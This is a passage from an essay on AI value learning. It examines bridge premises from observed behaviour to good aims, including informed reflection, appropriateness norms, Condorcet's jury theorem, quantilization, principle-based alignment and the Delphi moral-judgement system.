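A machine can't put workers into that state, so it has to work out what they would want. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes a method that could help, although he proposes it for a different problem, which is that people care about far more things than their behaviour ever reveals. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health. People value many things only because they expect them to lead to something else, so a machine that knows some of a person's values and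 beliefs can infer others. De Font-Reaulx expresses this with a formula:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the outcomes x that o affects

V(o) is the total value of an outcome o to the person, and r(o) is how much she values it for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the difference she thinks o makes to the expected value of x.

One of his examples is a person who values smoking only because of a false belief that it hardly affects health. Suppose that smoking is worth 5 units to her in itself and that a serious illness would cost her 100. She believes that smoking raises her risk of illness by 1 percentage point, but it really raises it by 20. The value of smoking to her is then:

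By her own beliefs: 5 − (0.01 × 100) = 4

With the true risk: 5 − (0.20 × 100) = −15

A machine that knew how her values depended on one another could calculate both numbers. De Font-Reaulx asks whether it should help her to smoke, but does not answer. He treats values as psychological facts, and both numbers are facts about her, since one measures what she wants and the other what she would want on informed reflection. If we add the premise that the good is what people would want on such reflection, the machine should use the second number, −15.

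That seems right for the smoker, because her only mistake is a false belief. But correcting beliefs does not change r(o). A man who wants strangers to suffer for its own sake may still want this however much he learns. Railton can accept this, because he was describing what is good for a person and gave a separate account of what is morally right, which considers everyone's interests. A machine that served only each person's informed wants would still need that second account, as it did when the employee had to choose between her pension and her parent's care.

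What counts as reflecting well is also unclear. Spizzirri points out that Christine Korsgaard, T. M. Scanlon and Jürgen Habermas all think we construct moral truths through rational procedures, but that such philosophers disagree about what a procedure of this kind would deliver, and that we cannot learn from any record of behaviour which of them is right. Reflection may not give a ranking at all. Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and loyalty have no common measure. If so, a perfectly informed worker might still have no correct way to weigh her own security against her duty to her parent. Spizzirri sometimes writes as if Berlin had proved this, which he did not. Still, anyone who relies on informed reflection has to hope that Berlin was wrong, or that the cases without an answer are few.

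In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against making preferences the target. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change over time and conflict across contexts. A machine that tries to satisfy a person's preferences must then choose between the preferences she has now and those she will have in ten years. Expected utility theory doesn't help, because it doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

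They propose instead to align each machine with standards that suit its social role, such as the role of a good assistant, and to have everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. The machine then uses people's preferences as evidence in doing its job. For example, a standard for pension advisers might require a machine to ask about a worker's debts before suggesting a higher contribution, even if most workers would rather skip the question.

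This has a practical advantage over asking what everyone would want on reflection, since people can agree about an adviser's duties while disagreeing about what makes a good retirement. It still needs the premise that agreement gives a standard its authority. Agreements also depend on who takes part and how badly each side needs a deal. If employers, pension funds and well-paid staff settle the duties of a pension adviser, the result may suit all of them but not a low-paid worker.

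### What a community approves of

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) think societies work because people who want different things have ways to prevent and settle conflicts, including a shared sense of appropriate behaviour. They don't believe that a shared aim lies beneath a society's disagreements. If they are right, following shared practice has some value even if a better practice exists.

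They separate three things that are easy to confuse with what is common:

- A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent.
- A sanction is anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval.
- A behaviour is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctions, shared across a large group of strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative.

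By these definitions, staying at the minimum pension contribution is common in Britain but probably neither conventional nor normative, even though the Second Pensions Commission called the minimum "more of a norm". Inertia explains it better than precedent does, and colleagues don't disapprove of someone who pays in more. The distance people keep from each other in conversation is different, because people notice when somebody stands too close, even though hardly anyone could state the rule.

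A learner that follows these definitions has an advantage over one that only counts what people do, because it also records how others respond. Kim and colleagues describe an intelligent wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians. They warn that on a crowded New York street the same method would produce a "demon wheelchair" that jostles people. But pedestrians complain about being jostled even where jostling is common. A wheelchair that also learned from these complaints could learn not to jostle people, even in New York.

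"Normative" in this sense describes what people encourage, which an observer can find out without approving of it. To conclude that a machine ought to act that way, we need the further premise that it ought to do what the community encourages. This premise is most plausible for conventions such as which side of a corridor to walk on, where the choice hardly matters as long as everybody makes the same one. It is least plausible when people use sanctions to keep a bad practice going, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a sense of what is appropriate can sustain such practices. Gentlemen in 1829 fought duels and despised men who refused, so a machine that learned from their approval and disapproval would have told Winchilsea to fight or apologise.

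A defender of convention could say that people change their practices together over time, and that a machine should wait for them to do so. A machine that overruled every custom it judged bad would be dangerous if its judgement were poor. That is a good reason to limit when the machine may overrule a custom, but not a reason to think the custom is good.

### Many judges

A machine could treat each person's judgement as evidence. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet showed how quickly such evidence can add up. Suppose 101 judges each answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

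The votes would look much the same in both cases, with about 60 judges on one side and 41 on the other. If the judges were known to be right 40% of the time, a machine could do the opposite of what most of them said and be right 98% of the time. But the votes don't show which kind of judges the machine has, so the premise that people are usually right about the question has to come from elsewhere.

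For some questions, we can check whether the typical answer is right. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) recall a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the true weight, and anyone who doubted it could weigh the ox. Talat and colleagues argue that treating morality the same way is a category error, because a moral question has no single answer that we can verify by observation.

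People who believe in objective moral facts may reply that such a question has an answer, whether or not we can verify it. Spizzirri seems right to respond that even if there are such facts, we still need to know whether a machine has found them or only the biases of the people it observed. We have no independent way to check the judges' accuracy. Sinhababu's test for contradictions can expose unreliable judges, but it can't show that the rest are right.

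The errors also have to be independent. Suppose that on three-quarters of questions each judge is right 70% of the time, and that on the other quarter a shared prejudice reduces this to 30%. On average, each judge is still right 60% of the time:

(0.75 × 0.7) + (0.25 × 0.3) = 0.6

But the majority of 101 judges is now almost always right on the first kind of question and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right about 75% of the time instead of 98%. Asking 10,001 judges would make no real difference. A machine also can't identify the second kind by looking for close votes, because about 70% of the judges agree on both kinds.

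Kim and colleagues mention a vote that shows how badly this can go. In 1838 Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted by 77 to 45 to deny Black men the right to vote. If the delegates had been independent judges who were each right 60% of the time, every vote in the majority's lead of 32 would have multiplied the odds in its favour by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Starting from even odds, a machine would have concluded that the majority was right with odds of:

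1.5³² ≈ 430,000 to 1

That conclusion is unwarranted, because the delegates shared the prejudices of their time and none of them stood to lose his own vote. Something similar may be true, to a lesser degree, of people who rate chatbots' answers after years of reading text by earlier chatbots.

The premise is most useful where people have each learned from their own experience, and where those who judged badly have had a chance to discover their mistake. Thousands of people's views on whether a promise to a friend matters more than a party are probably some evidence of which matters more. Their views on how much to save for old age are weaker evidence, because few of them have reached it.

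### Staying close to what people do

A more modest premise is that typical behaviour, good or not, rarely leads to disaster. Jessica Taylor based a method called quantilization on this premise in the mid-2010s. A quantilizer uses a reward function to score the things people typically do, then picks at random from the best-scoring part, such as the top tenth. It doesn't look for the action with the highest score because the reward function may be wrong.

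Suppose that 1 saver in 1,000 puts everything into the shares of one small company, and that a machine's reward function mistakenly gives this the highest score of all. A machine that maximises the reward does it for everyone. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth does it for at most:

0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.01

A machine that picks only from the top tenth of actions would ruin at most 1 saver in 100. Picking from that tenth makes each action in it ten times as frequent as before, so no action can become more than ten times as frequent. Designers can choose how much risk to accept. A machine that picks from the top hundredth makes better use of a good reward function, but it might ruin 1 saver in 10 if the function is bad.

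Typical behaviour includes many precautions that nobody has thought to write down. Leibo and colleagues discuss a cleaning robot that has to throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. In 2016 researchers saw this as a hard problem, because a designer would have to anticipate every exception in the reward function. Leibo and colleagues say that a designer can now simply tell a system based on a language model to behave as a human janitor would. The risk they see instead is that the system may lose track of its role.

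This premise requires less than the others, because people agree much more about what is disastrous than about what is good. But it depends on the machine acting in circumstances like those in which people acted. One saver who sells all her shares in a panic does little harm to anyone else. A machine that did the same for ten million savers on the same morning could crash the market. Similarly, most people cheat in small but significant ways, and Kim and colleagues think a machine that imitated this would do harm.

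Staying close to typical behaviour also doesn't prevent disasters that typical behaviour itself causes. If most workers save too little, a machine that chooses among their contribution rates may well save too little for its clients. The machine also can't do anything that nobody does, because it chooses only among actions people already take. A designer who adopts this premise therefore limits the damage but gives up much of the hope behind ambitious value learning.

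### Principles that people state

Kim and colleagues argue that designers should begin with moral principles. They call a machine's alignment mimetic if the machine imitates what people do, say or prefer, and anchored if designers tie its behaviour to things that are valuable in themselves, such as honesty, fairness and health. A machine with mimetic alignment would be as honest as the average person, while one with anchored alignment would always be honest, apart from familiar exceptions, such as when a deranged gunman asks where your spouse is.

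They consider the simplest bridge premise, that machines ought to have our values. They agree that it would make the argument from behaviour to good aims valid, but reject it because people cheat and because it is self-defeating, since people don't want to have all the values they observe in others. This is a good argument against copying the values people show in their behaviour, but a much weaker one against copying the values they would endorse, since someone who dislikes other people's dishonesty is already appealing to values they endorse.

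The principle they discuss in most detail, which comes from work by Hooker and Kim, tests an agent's reasons for an action. For someone who steals a watch from a shop, it works like this:

1. State her reasons. She wants the watch, and she can get away with taking it.
2. Suppose that everyone who has these reasons acts on them.
3. Ask whether she could rationally believe that her reasons would still hold. She couldn't, because the shop would install better security and she would no longer get away with it.

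She therefore acts wrongly, and we can conclude this without asking how many people steal or disapprove of stealing. Evidence about common behaviour is still useful in the third step, because whether shops would respond to mass theft is a factual question that observation or a poll could help to answer. Kim and colleagues call this combination hybrid alignment. It is attractive because it uses evidence about people for questions that such evidence can answer.

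However, the test can condemn harmless acts. Suppose a man shops on Tuesday evenings because he likes quiet shops and his is quiet then. If everyone who liked quiet shops went on Tuesday evenings, the shops would be crowded, so his reasons fail in the same way as the thief's. They could instead be described as a plan to shop at whatever time is quietest, which everyone could follow because the crowds would spread out. Kim and colleagues do require the test to use the most general reasons that the agent takes to justify the action. But to apply the test to other people, a machine would have to know which description fits each of them, and it may not be able to infer from behaviour alone whether the man wants to shop on Tuesdays in particular or whenever it is quietest.

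If a machine has several principles, they will also conflict. Hooker and Kim add rules about respecting people's autonomy and maximising utility, and a machine that could make a worker richer by overriding her choice would have to break one of them. Spizzirri makes the same complaint about telling a chatbot to be helpful and harmless. When someone asks for dangerous information, those instructions identify the conflict but don't resolve it.

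Stated principles are easier to criticise than a premise hidden in a formula, but they need justification just as much. Some also come from the sources that designers wanted to avoid. For example, Anderson and Anderson, whose work Kim and colleagues review, train a system on the intuitions of professional ethicists, but Kim and colleagues cite research which found that ethicists' intuitions were not markedly different from other people's.

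People could instead tell a machine their principles. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a system that stores, for each behaviour and place, an evaluation (obligatory, optional or forbidden) and a separate estimate of how often the behaviour happens. Telling it "You should not steal" changes only the evaluation, while "People sometimes steal" changes only the frequency estimate.

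Olson and Forbus trained the system on 100 sentences of these two kinds, mixed with 135 sentences that introduced no norm. It recognised all 100 and wrongly found norms in only 4 of the others. It then correctly answered all 47 questions about evaluations and all 47 about frequencies. The sentences were simple, and the researchers wrote some of them, but the result shows that a machine can distinguish what is common from what is approved when people state them separately. Olson and Forbus say they did not test whether the norms the system learned were desirable.

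Frequency also comes back in when people disagree. The system treats each sentence as 90% trustworthy and combines the sentences by a standard rule for weighing evidence. Suppose that two people say you may eat on the bus and two say you must not. The system gives each view a weight of about 0.5. Then a third person says you must not. "Forbidden" is now correct if both of the permissive sentences are untrustworthy and at least one of the three prohibitions can be trusted:

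0.1² × (1 − 0.1³) = 0.00999

The matching figure for "optional" is 0.1³ × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.00099, and there is a chance of 0.00001 that nobody can be trusted. The rule discards the combinations that contradict each other, which leaves:

0.00999 ÷ (0.00999 + 0.00099 + 0.00001) ≈ 0.91

That is above the system's threshold of 0.9, so a vote of three to two is enough for it to classify eating on the bus as forbidden. The system leaves people's behaviour out of the evaluation, but it still bases the evaluation on a count of what people say, as though they were independent and reliable judges.

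### Delphi

The best-known attempt to learn morality from ordinary people's judgements is Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. According to the team's earlier paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), many of the situations came from Reddit and others from an advice column. Delphi labels "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong.

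The researchers wanted to predict people's moral judgements, and they released the data without endorsing the judgements in it. They took their approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for the patterns behind many people's moral judgements. Delphi matched the annotators 92.8% of the time on situations it had not seen. GPT-4, given no examples, matched them 79.5% of the time.

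Jiang and colleagues take this gap as a sign that general language models have only a limited moral sense, but the gap doesn't show this, because a model that disagreed with the annotators for good reasons would also have scored below Delphi. The annotators were mostly white, educated Americans, and *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that Delphi tends to mirror the moral principles associated with their demographic groups. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that existing tests focus mainly on whether a model matches human judgements. Treating a high score on such a test as a sign of good judgement requires assuming that the people the model matches are good judges.

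Talat and colleagues deny that Delphi is descriptive at all. In their view, a moral judgement prescribes how things ought to be, so a machine that generates such judgements creates and reinforces norms whatever its builders intended. An anthropologist can report moral judgements without making them, but Delphi outputs "it's wrong" rather than "most of our annotators would call this wrong", so readers have little reason to take its output as a report.

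Better wording would deal with part of this objection, but not with how people use the output. Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for a story-writing program, and human readers rated the resulting stories as more caring and fair than those of other methods. That is a reasonable use, but using it to select sentences goes beyond reporting opinions. The public demonstration went less well. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors soon got Delphi to produce offensive pronouncements, and within days the website added a disclaimer. It later required users to accept terms and conditions before asking anything. Delphi also labelled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful.

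Delphi's data also mix several kinds of "bad". Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi gave negative verdicts on drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy, drinking coffee if you are a Mormon, and cleaning a toilet with a national flag. These are matters of health, religion and politics, and a learner that treats them all as moral can't distinguish moral wrongs from health risks.

In one of their own tests, the researchers combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often when they concerned people who were poor or homeless. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", so that the sentences described an ideal instead of the world, it disagreed with only 0.2%. Some of the original disagreements may therefore have been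 accurate descriptions of a world in which poor people can't exercise their rights. That explanation is less plausible for the disagreements that remained. The researchers could count either kind as an error only because they had assumed that everybody has these rights, a principle they took from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and not from their annotators.

They then tried to correct Delphi. One version learned from extra judgements on questions that Delphi had got wrong in its public demonstration, and its disagreements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. Ordinary people again supplied the new judgements, but the researchers chose the questions. Another version adds ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as the rule against killing. It breaks a situation into parts, judges them using both Delphi and the rules, and looks for the overall verdict with the fewest contradictions.

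By 1971, Rawls had come to think that moral theory should work in both directions, sometimes revising a principle because it clashes with a judgement we are sure of, and sometimes giving up a widespread judgement because it clashes with a principle. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium. As a bridge premise, it has an advantage over relying on judgements or principles alone, because it doesn't require either to be infallible. But minimising contradictions doesn't determine whether a machine should revise the judgement or the principle. If a prejudice is common enough, the machine may treat the principle that conflicts with it as the mistake.

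Talat and colleagues think that people must settle such conflicts by argument, and that a machine trained on a fixed set of judgements takes away their chance to object. They call this "populism without democracy", since it appeals to the majority without letting anyone take part. Their examples of moral progress are the abolition of slavery and the growing acceptance of gay people, both of which came from people who disagreed with the majority. A system like Delphi, trained in a slaveholding state in 1850, would have scored higher if it ignored the abolitionists' views.
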